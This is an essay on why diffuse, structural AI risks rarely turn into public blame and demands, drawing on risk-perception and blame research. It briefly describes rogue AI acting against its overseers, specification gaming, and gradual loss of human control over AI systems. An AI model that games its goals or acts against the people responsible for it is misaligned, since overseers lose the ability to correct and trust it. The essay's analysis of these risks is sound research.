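# Diffuse and concrete framings of AI risk: why public worry rarely settles on an actor, a decision or a failure

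## What makes a risk diffuse or concrete

Risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are the harms that AI systems, and the people who build and use them, may cause. They range from everyday fraud to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some have an identifiable event and culprit, but the harm from a *diffuse risk* spreads over so many people, causes and years that no single event or culprit represents it. A *concrete framing* presents a risk through at least one specific image, victim, culprit, decision or date. A communicator can give even a very diffuse risk a concrete framing, because diffuseness is a property of the risk and not of how it is presented.

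The difference matters in politics because people need someone to direct their demands to, and experts rate several diffuse risks among the most serious. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. The five with the highest expected severity over the next five years were power centralization, false information, dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks. For power centralization, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion) at over 10% even if organisations adopt practical countermeasures. These figures are averages of expert opinion, not measured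 frequencies. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most exposed, and gave developers and governance bodies most of the responsibility. Saeri and colleagues warn that even a well-understood risk can persist when responsibility for it is diffuse.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Until a few years ago, most discussion of AI risk divided it into misuse by a person and failure of a system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division left out a great deal. *Misuse* is the unethical use of AI, most clearly when it is malicious, as when someone makes a deepfake (a realistic synthetic video or recording) to disrupt politics. In an *accident*, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. *Structure* is the environment of incentives and competition in which people build and use AI, which can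 cause harm even when every system works as designed and nobody misuses one.

With misuse and accidents, an observer can point to one agent, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, who could have made the harm much less likely by acting differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective starts from situations where changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. They compare these to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as intended, but interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this helped to bring on and widen a war that many states entered defensively.

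Whether a case looks diffuse or concrete depends on how far back an inquiry traces its causes. After a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018, commentators first blamed brittle vision software. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that braking off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. People could therefore attribute the same death to a technical fault, a decision by identifiable people, or a pattern of career and market pressure.

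Current classifications use a similar division under other names. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses misuse, misalignment (roughly, AI systems behaving in ways their makers did not want) and systemic effects. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise definition. It uses "structural" only for harms from the interplay of many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. A *structural risk* in this sense arises from incentives, institutions and many people's choices, rather than from one accident or one malicious user.

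The word "structural" has a political drawback, which Rohin Shah, first author on the DeepMind paper, raised in a comment on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He wrote that when a company deploys a product, people still assign blame for an "accident". They call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, for example, and blame Boeing for them. "Structural", he wrote, sounds much more as if no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. That is a fair description of how the word sounds, but institutions can still act on structural risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to legislatures, agencies and courts, which can alter the pressures on everyone at once through regulation and liability. A legislature's failure to set a rule is also a decision, though a less visible one than an engineer's decision to disable a brake.

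### Three structural risks

*Power concentration* means that AI gives a few companies, officials or states control that others can no longer check. Suppose a governor wants to remove thousands of opponents from a benefits register. Today clerks must process the order, and some of them can refuse, stall or call a journalist. If software does the clerks' work, the governor no longer needs their cooperation. Shah and colleagues discuss, under misuse, how automation makes a bad actor less dependent on other people's help. But a series of well-meaning offices may have replaced the clerks years earlier to save money, without misusing anything.

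*Erosion of oversight* is the gradual loss of people's and institutions' ability to see, question and correct what AI systems and their makers do. In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) gives the example of public officials who use an AI system to help them make decisions, such as those on welfare benefits. The official remains accountable for the decision but may lack the knowledge to judge whether the system's output is justified, and where cases have piled up, a thorough review only adds delay.

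*Loss of shared truth* is the weakening of the common facts and trusted sources that public argument depends on. For example, a recording of a mayor taking a bribe might appear a week before a vote. Even if it is genuine, half the town might call it a fabrication while the other half takes it as proof, with no one trusted by both sides to settle the matter. Shah and colleagues list among their structural risks the general worry that people may find it hard to know what to trust if most information is AI-generated, a situation that no single forgery brings about.

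### From worry to demand

People can worry about any of these things without asking anyone for anything. The classic account of how a bad experience turns into a demand comes from the sociology of law. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) describes three steps that an injury can go through before it reaches a court.

In *naming*, a person comes to see an experience as an injury. Shipyard workers who installed insulation long assumed they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a ground for compensation, only when they began to see their condition as a problem. In *blaming*, the injury becomes a grievance because the worker holds his employer or the asbestos manufacturer responsible. He has to feel wronged and believe that something might be done, however unlikely that is in practice. A complaint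 about the weather, or perhaps inflation, does not qualify because it is against no one in particular. In *claiming*, he asks the party he holds responsible for a remedy. If that party refuses, stalls or offers only part of it, the two have a dispute. Felstiner and colleagues stress that most cases end early because people never see the injury, never blame anyone, or complain only to those close to them.

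Blaming packs several judgements together, and a diffuse risk can fail at any of them. Separating them gives a chain of five links:

1. People notice a harm. They have to learn of it, and to regard it as a wrong rather than as the way things are.
2. They find a cause, which means connecting the harm to something that people or organisations did.
3. They hold someone responsible: a person or body that ought to have acted otherwise.
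4. They identify a decision that this person or body could change, such as a product release, a contract or a missing rule.
5. They demand a remedy from someone able to provide it.

Research on the psychology of blame supports the distinction between diffuse and concrete risks. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) describe how an observer detects that an event broke a norm and then works out whether an agent caused it. If no person or group caused the event, the observer may feel angry, sad or worried but has no one to blame. If an agent did cause it, the observer asks whether the agent acted intentionally. For an intentional act, the amount of blame depends on the agent's reasons. For an unintentional one, it depends on whether the agent should have prevented the event and whether the agent could have. Structural harms are unintended by definition, so blame for them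 depends on that obligation and ability. Saeri and colleagues similarly define responsibility by who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen.

The decision gets its own link because it shows what an actor could have done differently. *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* reports three experiments in which participants judged people who had acted identically but differed in whether they knew something relevant to the outcome. Participants rated the knowledgeable people as more of a cause because they could imagine more ways those people could have changed the outcome. Applying this finding to companies and ministries is an extrapolation, but a plausible one. A reader who can picture the meeting at which executives might have delayed a product has more to hold against them than a reader who knows only that they were in charge.

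The five links work better as a checklist than as a sequence, because people do not always go through them in order. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, observed that the stages of naming, blaming and claiming are indistinct, which makes grievances hard to count. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to Malle and colleagues, argues that judgements of blame and causal reasoning may influence each other. In an example from Felstiner and colleagues, a woman described on television how she had won damages after Chicago police strip-searched her during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women then telephoned the station with similar stories, so her completed claim helped others to voice their own grievances.

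### Vivid and attributable

A threat is *vivid* when people can easily picture it. It is *attributable* when they can trace it to a person or body that made a decision and could have made a different one. A car crash is often both, which makes the two properties easy to confuse. Asbestosis was attributable without being vivid. Employers and manufacturers were to blame, but there was little to picture beyond men slowly running short of breath. Almost anyone can picture a robot uprising, but it is hard to trace to a decision. It is the fictional form of *rogue AI*, an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Vividness helps a threat win attention, which is the first link, but it doesn't guarantee the other four.

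| Link | Robot uprising | A teenager's death after chatbot use | Power concentration | Loss of shared truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a harm | Easy to imagine, mostly from fiction | One victim, one date | Hard: services go on running | Partial: people sense distrust but cannot date it |
| Finding a cause | The machine's own will | Open to dispute, but the conversations can serve as evidence | Many mergers, contracts and automated jobs | Many forgeries, feeds and habits |
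| Holding someone responsible | The machine | The company behind the chatbot | A whole industry, or nobody | Forgers, platforms, developers and audiences together |
| Identifying a decision | None, unless someone asks who built and released it | Opening the product to minors; leaving out a safeguard | One contract or merger, if someone singles it out | Seldom one whose reversal would restore trust |
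| Demanding a remedy | "Stop the machines", with no addressee | Damages, age limits, a change of design | A general call for checks on power | General advice to be careful online |

The robot uprising is only partly concrete because its culprit is a machine, which nobody can sue or vote out of office. The early explanation of the Uber crash had the same weakness, since it blamed brittle vision software and left out the engineers who had switched off the car's emergency braking. A story about rogue AI can include the people responsible. Shah and colleagues trace misalignment partly to *specification gaming*, in which a system exploits flaws in the goals or training data that its designers gave it. If the story includes the people who set those goals and approved the system's release, a rogue AI looks more like the 737 MAX, a defective product with a manufacturer.

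Only the chatbot death has a definite entry in every row, and even there the company can dispute the cause. The victim may also get a narrower remedy than they wanted. Felstiner and colleagues point out that some victims of a defective product want the manufacturer to make it safer for everyone, but for unintentional harms of this kind courts only award money to the claimant.

The two structural risks already pose problems at the top of the table, and they pose more in law. Kommerskollegium's *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade, describes EU rules on AI as designed for identifiable incidents, individual harm and clear causality. Effects that build up gradually across a population are hard to link to a specific actor or legal breach, and many are lawful. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*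 argues that a focus on individual responsibility hides systemic failures. Advice to be careful online fits that pattern, since it puts the responsibility on the people with the least control over what reaches them.

### Concern, salience, blame and action

Surveys often blur four things that are separate in the chain. *Concern* is how worried people say they are when asked. *Salience* is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think matter. It is relative because people have limited time and attention, as the political science site Good Authority explains. *Blame attribution* is the judgement that a particular person or body caused a harm and should answer for it. *Action* is what people do next, such as complaining, suing, protesting, changing their vote or giving up a product.

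A person can think a distant threat is serious without counting it among today's problems. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) reports a September 2009 experiment that randomly assigned about 900 American adults to one of four versions of a question. When asked for the most important problem facing the country today, 49% named the economy or unemployment and 1% named global warming or the environment. When asked for the most serious problem the world will face in the future "if nothing is done to stop it", 10% named the economy and 25% named global warming or the environment, which made it the most common answer. In a telephone survey two months later, the share naming global warming or the environment was similarly higher with the second wording, at 21% compared with 2%.

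Rankings are also an imperfect measure of how important an issue is to people. Jennings and Wlezien (2011) found in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* that when people name the most important issue, their answers mostly reflect how bad a problem looks at the time. They concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive".

Measures of concern and salience don't show whom people blame. In Yeager and colleagues' telephone survey, 76% wanted the federal government to put a lot or a great deal of effort into serious future problems. Those respondents said who should act, but not who was at fault or which decision could be reversed. Anger isn't a reliable sign of blame either. Malle and colleagues note that people get angry at bad weather and physical pain, and can be angry without knowing why, whereas someone who blames must be able to give grounds. And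 a person with a grievance may tell only friends about it. To learn whether worry about AI has become a demand, a pollster would have to ask whom respondents hold responsible, which decision they want that party to change, and what they have done about it.

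## How vivid threats win attention

People notice a threat more readily when they can picture it, remember an example of it and feel afraid of it. Psychologists learned most of this by studying older hazards such as nuclear power and disease, and have only recently run experiments on AI. Their work helps explain why people notice some harms and miss others, although one of its most famous findings has replicated poorly.

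### Memory and dread

The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea in 1973. In one of their experiments, people listened to a list of 39 names. When the list contained 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, most listeners thought it had more women. They remembered the famous names more easily, so they judged that there were more of them.

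People usually do well to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, because common things tend to be easier to recall. This misleads them when something other than frequency makes an example memorable, such as heavy news coverage or a violent death. In a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, Americans judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, although stroke killed roughly eleven times as many people.

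Anyone who doubts their impression of how common car accidents are can check the statistics. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein contrasted such hazards with ones that were then very new, such as nuclear power and recombinant DNA, which had much less of a record to check. The worst AI risks also lack such a record. Someone who tries to think of an AI catastrophe has no real case to recall, but has probably seen several in films.

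People's fear of a hazard also depends on qualities other than its death toll. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, reviewed surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable or deadly they seemed. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so he reduced them to two main dimensions. *Dread risk* is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and that put some people in danger for the benefit of others. *Unknown risk* is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Laypeople's sense of danger followed dread most closely, and the more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed expected deaths more closely. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a guide for journalists, illustrates the difference with a plane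 crash, which kills many people at once in one place, and heart disease, which kills far more people one at a time.

This evidence suggests that a threat can be frightening without a villain or a date. In an earlier survey of thirty technologies and activities, people rated nuclear power at or near the bad extreme on every quality, including delayed and unknown effects. Several diffuse AI risks would probably score badly on some of the same qualities. People wouldn't choose to be exposed to power concentration, for example, and its effects would be slow to appear. But researchers named the hazards for the people in these surveys, so the answers show how people feel about a hazard once it is named, not whether they would notice it unprompted.

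### Distance and the missing villain

According to *construal level theory*, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, people think more abstractly about an event the more distant it is. An event can be distant because it is far away in time or space, because it happens to people unlike oneself, or because it is hypothetical. Someone who is moving house next year may think about a fresh start, but a week before the move they may think about boxes and a van.

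Under the theory, a distant threat can look very grave because abstract thinking brings out values and purposes, while practical details compete for attention when a threat is close. Distance therefore need not reduce worry, which would fit Yeager and colleagues' finding that far more people name global warming when asked about the future.

Human extinction caused by AI is a distant threat because it is both in the future and hypothetical. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages centred on it have not mobilised people for long. They point to several psychological barriers: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find nothing in the story about their own lives. They recommend talking about nearer harms instead.

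The best-known version of this argument is about climate change. In a *Los Angeles Times* essay that he reposted on his blog as *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), the psychologist Daniel Gilbert asked why Americans feared terrorism more than global warming. His answer was that the human brain evolved to respond to threats with four features:

- **They are personal.** Someone intends the harm. Gilbert noted that people worried more about anthrax, with an annual death toll of roughly zero, than about influenza, which killed at least a quarter of a million people a year.
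- **They are immoral.** People act when something insults or disgusts them, and no society has a moral rule about atmospheric chemistry.
- **They are immediate.** People duck a ball without thinking, but planning for remote dangers is a recent and less reliable ability.
- **They are abrupt.** People accept slow changes that they would reject overnight. Los Angeles drivers put up with traffic that had thickened over decades, and Gilbert thought they would have shut down the city if it had happened in a day.

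A gradual erosion of oversight has none of these features. Suppose an agency automates its case reviews one office at a time to save money. Nobody intends harm, saving money isn't disgusting, and each day is much like the one before.

Gilbert's essay is persuasive, but it relies on well-chosen comparisons, not on an experiment that varied the four features. Nuclear power fits his argument poorly, because people dreaded the technology even though its operators meant no harm and its worst effects might take years to appear. Climate change also fits poorly, because it has since brought very large crowds into the streets without there being a villain of the kind he had in mind. The four features probably make it easier for a threat to get attention, but evidently a threat can get attention without them.

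### Machines with intentions

Unlike a slow process, the machine in a rogue AI story wants something and acts to get it, so the audience can follow it as they would a human enemy. In films it usually also has a body, and there is some evidence that the body matters.

In 2017, Britain's Royal Society published research on what the public thought of machine learning. Rodriguez reported in *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* that people saw more risk in household robots and self-driving cars than in software that forecasts crime or diagnoses disease. They worried most that a robot might physically hurt them, a factor the researchers called "embodiment". But part of the gap may have come from the examples participants saw. The researcher Julia Powles pointed out that they had seen a particularly striking case of machine learning in breast cancer diagnosis, and then felt confident that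 misdiagnosis would not occur. That example may have reduced the risk they saw in medical software, just as a memorable disaster can make a technology seem more dangerous.

A British survey of 1,078 people from the same period also found robots prominent in people's idea of AI. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) asked respondents how they would describe AI to a friend, and 25% of the 622 who answered mentioned robots. The researchers worried that this could turn attention towards "gun-toting killer robots" and away from problems such as algorithmic bias. But 51% of respondents were concerned that people might rely too much on machines and lose their place in jobs and relationships, and 51% that people might come to prefer AI to human company, while about 45% were concerned that computers might become more powerful than humans. The question about computers' power did not mention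 robots or violence, so respondents may not have pictured a robot uprising like those in films. Both surveys also date from before ChatGPT, when few people had knowingly used a system that could hold a conversation.

If intention makes machines frightening, describing AI in human terms might be enough to alarm people. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 815 American adults. Most of them read seven or eight pages of neutral articles, either about large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or about recommendation systems such as Netflix's. The articles on each subject came in two versions with the same content. Where one said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered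 questions on 13 measures, including loss of control, replacement of workers and responsibility for harm.

The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the last, whether AI would match human teachers. The researchers conclude that any immediate effect is modest, but they leave open whether years of such language could have a larger effect.

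Another 97 people read articles that warned openly about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they took a darker view of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change) and had less confidence in safety testing (a factor of about 37). The evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control was inconclusive. Their rankings of how responsible users and developers are for harm seem to have stayed about the same. In the chain from worry to demand, the articles strengthened the first link and left the third roughly unchanged. The study had no comparison group for these readers, but a change this clear is unlikely to come from answering similar questions twice.

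Hou and colleagues tested vocabulary, which is only a small part of what makes a rogue machine frightening. Calling a recommendation system a "smart engine" doesn't describe it as planning to hurt anyone. The experiment is good evidence against the belief that verbs like "think" alarm readers by themselves. It didn't test Gilbert's claim about intention, because nobody in it read about the same harm both with and without a scheming machine.

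### One victim or many

A threat also becomes easier to picture when people see someone it has hurt. The *identifiable victim effect* is the tendency to do more for a specific person than for anonymous people described by statistics. When a child known as "Baby Jessica" fell into a well in Texas in 1987, the public sent more than $700,000.

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, found that people might give more to a specific victim even without details that help them picture the person. They asked for donations towards a house for a needy family, and told some people that the family "has been selected" and others that it "will be selected". People gave more when the family had already been chosen, although nobody learned which family it was and neither group had more to picture.

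*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the classic experiment, in which 121 people at a Pennsylvania university earned $5 for filling in a survey and could give any of it to Save the Children. Half of them first read a short lesson explaining that people respond more to individuals than to statistics. Among those who didn't get the lesson, people who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17 on average, while people who saw a picture of a little girl with a short description of her gave $2.83. Among those who did, gifts to the girl averaged only $1.36, and gifts in response to the statistics were about the same as without the lesson, at $1.26, so the lesson made people less generous overall. Across the whole experiment, showing an individual accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations.

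Later evidence points to a much smaller effect, perhaps none. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05, which corresponds to 0.25% of the variation in people's responses. The effect was reliable mainly under particular conditions, such as when a request for money came with a photograph of a single child in poverty. Three of the largest studies, including one with 12,802 participants, found almost no effect. Maier and colleagues then reanalysed the same literature, found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, and put the average correlation at 0.002. They also tried to reproduce the Save the Children result. FORRT's entry on *Sympathy and callousness*, in an online atlas of replications, lists their attempt as failed, with an effect that rounds to zero and is very unlikely to exceed 0.3% of the variation.

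A close replication of a related experiment by Kogut and Ritov also found no effect. In it, 1,835 Americans read about one sick child or eight, with or without names and pictures. Neither the number of children nor the identifying details changed how much people were willing to give, how upset they felt or how responsible they felt. *The elusive power of the individual victim* also reports no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many, including in support for policies, which matters more to most AI campaigners than donations do. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples with 13,259 people, did find, however, that people help less as the group of victims grows. That finding concerns the number of victims rather than how identifiable they are, and a group of eight can be as identifiable as a single child.

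By identifying a victim, a communicator may change what people feel more than what they do. In the experiments reported in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identified victims produced the expected emotions but did not reliably raise donations.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, that fits this more modest expectation. The researchers wrote short stories about AI risks including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one giving the scale of the problem in statistics. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, read one story each and rated their concern about AI risks before and after. All the stories raised concern, and the ones about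 individuals raised it more. The difference, 0.06 on the concern measure, was statistically significant but small, so a communicator who has only statistics loses little.

The researchers also used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third factor. About 0.04 of the 0.06 passed through how vivid readers found the story, and almost nothing passed through how controllable the risk seemed. The remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero. This is suggestive, but the researchers asked readers how vivid the story was and did not vary vividness separately. Readers who were worried by the story for some other reason might also have called it vivid.

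The write-up is also inconsistent about vividness. According to the text, readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, but according to a figure caption, they found them less vivid. The reported numbers support the text. The researchers coded individual victims as 1 and statistical victims as 2, and the effect through vividness was negative. If vivid stories raise concern, the statistical stories must have been less vivid. The caption could be right only if more vivid stories made people less concerned, which would contradict the study's main conclusion. The caption is therefore probably a mistake, and the researchers have posted the data so that anyone can check.

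The most compelling story in the experiment was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI system had designed. It was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports. A writer can therefore give a future risk a victim by inventing one. But an invented case may teach people something false, and the post suggests that the television series *Chernobyl* may have misled people about nuclear power in this way. A comment on the LessWrong copy of the post makes a related objection to "literal genie" examples, in which an AI system carries out a badly phrased wish with disastrous results. Such stories are easy to remember, but the commenter says current systems understand people's intentions reasonably well.

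### Naming the harm

A survey of 139 students at one American university, most of them in computer science and data science, seems at first to contradict the usual advice to communicators to be concrete. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, asked the students to rate their concern about 12 named risks, such as "privacy/data security", from 1 to 5, and to rate how risky they found ten realistic uses of AI, such as a smart-home assistant that learns its owner's habits. The average was 3.70 for the named risks and 3.10 for the scenarios. The paper also gives the scenario average as 2.98, which is the average of its ten individual scores, so the true gap is probably somewhat larger.

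The gap was widest where the harm was hardest to see in the product. Students rated psychological impacts at 3.63 when the risk was named and at 2.38 in a scenario about an assistant that manages tasks and routines. Social inequality was rated 3.55 when named and 2.43 in a scenario about an adaptive learning platform. The gap was much smaller for autonomous weapons, where the scenario described drones responding to threats and most readers would probably see the danger unprompted. For bias in hiring, the gap was not statistically significant.

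Yu and colleagues connect the result to construal level theory and suggest that abstract labels prompt people to evaluate a technology more broadly. A simpler explanation is that the scenarios didn't describe what could go wrong. Students who read about the smart-home assistant had to think of the privacy problem themselves, whereas the label "privacy/data security" named it for them. The two ratings also measure different things, since someone can be very worried about privacy in general and still think a particular assistant is fairly safe.

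The scenarios described a product and a setting but no victim, culprit or bad decision, so they were concrete about the technology but not about the harm. Among the named risks, the vaguest, "general AI risks", scored lowest at 2.99, about a full point below privacy and misuse. The students were more concerned when the survey named a particular harm, which supports being specific about the harm rather than just the technology.

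This matters most for the structural risks, because the products that contribute to them often look useful. A scenario about software that clears a backlog of benefit claims will mostly make readers think of shorter queues. To show them the erosion of oversight, the writer has to include a claimant whom the software wrongly turned down and an official who could not explain why. The students in Yu and colleagues' survey did not rate any such scenario, so it remains untested whether one would worry people more than the name of the risk alone.

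## Why structural risks lack a visible event or culprit

A writer can illustrate the erosion of oversight with one claimant and one official who cannot explain a decision, but the risk involves thousands of offices. Most of them adopted their software for sensible reasons, and many never made a serious mistake with it. A great many people each contributed a little to the overall loss of oversight, most of them gained something by doing so, and nobody can say with confidence what would have happened if they had acted differently.

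### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called one part of this difficulty the *problem of many hands*. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) wrote that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. But in *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that investigators can usually find more of the individuals responsible than people expect, if they don't accept the usual excuses.

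On the standard view, a person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was necessary for it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. People in large organisations can easily deny that they meet each condition. An employee can say that if she hadn't done it, someone else would have, which is often true where staff are interchangeable. But her replacement could say the same, as could anyone who replaced him, which would leave nobody responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, assuming nobody else was about to produce the same outcome.

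He is also sceptical of officials who say they had no choice, because they usually mean that they disliked the choices they had. Perhaps American regulators had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could have made the companies spend more on safety. Ignorance is a weak excuse too when the mistake was predictable. An executive who rewards speed should expect some crews to cut corners, even without knowing which ones.

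Whether an investigator finds anyone to blame depends heavily on how they describe the outcome. After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, it might have been impossible to name an individual who caused "the environmental harm", but it was easier to find people responsible for failing to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Thompson accepts that this approach has a limit, because even if an investigator found every individual fault behind a disaster, together they could still fall short of the harm.

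Braham and van Hees separate two situations often lumped together as "many hands". In a *responsibility void*, several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. In *fragmented responsibility*, several people are responsible, but for different features of the outcome. Under Shah and colleagues' definition of a structural risk, no one person could have prevented the harm by acting differently, which is close to a responsibility void. In many real cases, though, responsibility is probably fragmented. If a benefits agency automates its reviews, a minister may be responsible for the savings target, a supplier for the error rate and a manager for dismissing the staff who handled appeals. A claimant who has lost any practical way to challenge a decision would have a complaint against each of them, but no single complaint would cover the whole loss.

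Sometimes the culprit is missing because investigators decided not to look for one. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for this. The commission wrote that its aim "has not been to assign individual blame", and one of its chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". The commission blamed a "failure of imagination" and used phrases such as "information was not shared", which leave out who failed to share it. Thompson's practical objection is that a reader of the report couldn't tell which jobs needed redesigning. The commission on the Gulf spill, by contrast, traced the blowout's immediate causes to "a series of identifiable mistakes".

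### Small steps and no threshold

Both of those commissions had a date to work back from. Kasirzadeh (2024) says in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that most writing on existential risk from AI assumes the catastrophe will have a date too. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event" rather than several events that are bad in total. She calls this assumption the *decisive* hypothesis, in which a very advanced AI system does something abrupt that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

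Her alternative is the *accumulative* hypothesis. Smaller disruptions build up and interact, each leaving society a little less able to cope with the next, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but together can change the climate irreversibly. In a thought experiment set in 2040, forged content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into networked household devices, both democracies and dictatorships monitor their citizens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The forgers, criminals, governments and employers are each to blame for part of this, but none of them set out to bring down civilisation.

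An accumulative catastrophe does end with an event, which could make attribution harder. Kasirzadeh says the trigger may be modest, because the system is already fragile by then. If a power station failed and a weakened society collapsed, people would probably investigate the power station. Similarly, in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche analogy, what set the snow moving is easier to find than what made the slope steep.

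Kasirzadeh writes of critical thresholds but leaves their values to other research, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to turn the theory into a political demand. A legislature can set a limit on alcohol in a driver's blood, so that even a small breach is clearly a breach. It is hard to imagine an equivalent limit for surveillance or for trust in institutions. Without one, the people who take the next step can always argue that it is no bigger than the last.

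*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control in similar terms, as an unintentional risk with many agents and no single defining event. It adds that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs. People seeking a remedy would therefore have to direct more of their demands to the governments that deal with the consequences and fewer to the companies that build the systems.

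### When each step is an improvement

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why people might take all these steps willingly. They start by observing that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think people may have more influence, though less visibly, because the systems cannot run without them. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of American GDP. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders.

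If AI systems come to do this work better and more cheaply, people will no longer be needed for it, and there will be much less reason to serve them. The paper's closest existing example is the *rentier state*, a government that lives on oil revenue or similar income. Such governments depend less on their citizens' taxes, and their citizens tend to take less part in politics. This could happen on a larger scale without any AI system seeking power or any person planning it. A company that insists on close human supervision loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps human administrators falls behind one that automates.

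People might also be better off for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues describe a *relative disempowerment* in which the economy grows, crime falls and public services improve, while people's share of the decisions shrinks. Someone checking the usual statistics for harm would see only improvement. In the worst case, *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to afford land, energy and food even though the economy is very rich. The harm would be obvious by then, but people might have little power left to do anything about it.

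The early damage is to institutions, so there is no injured person to photograph. Elections still take place, and politicians still debate and sign laws, although AI systems draft the laws and advise on what they mean. But voters and legislators are less able to change the outcome, and they would mostly discover this by trying and failing.

Such a society is also hard to compare with what it would otherwise have been. Kulveit and colleagues note that people rarely recognise how much institutions' dependence on human work protects them, because nobody has seen what happens without that dependence. A patient with asbestosis could compare himself with men who had never handled asbestos, but there is no country, identical apart from its use of AI, where citizens kept their influence.

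### Objections to the gradual story

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues portray the public as far too passive. In his view they remain largely *technological determinists*, who treat technology as the main force in history and society as something it acts on. The feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, whereas real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes reverse course. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

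Jedlička predicts that the largest disruption may come from people's expectations. Customers who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect to lose control to machines may likewise act long before they lose it. He calls such a break in social life a *social singularity*. If he is right, the gradual risks may still lead to visible events, such as strikes, protests and bans.

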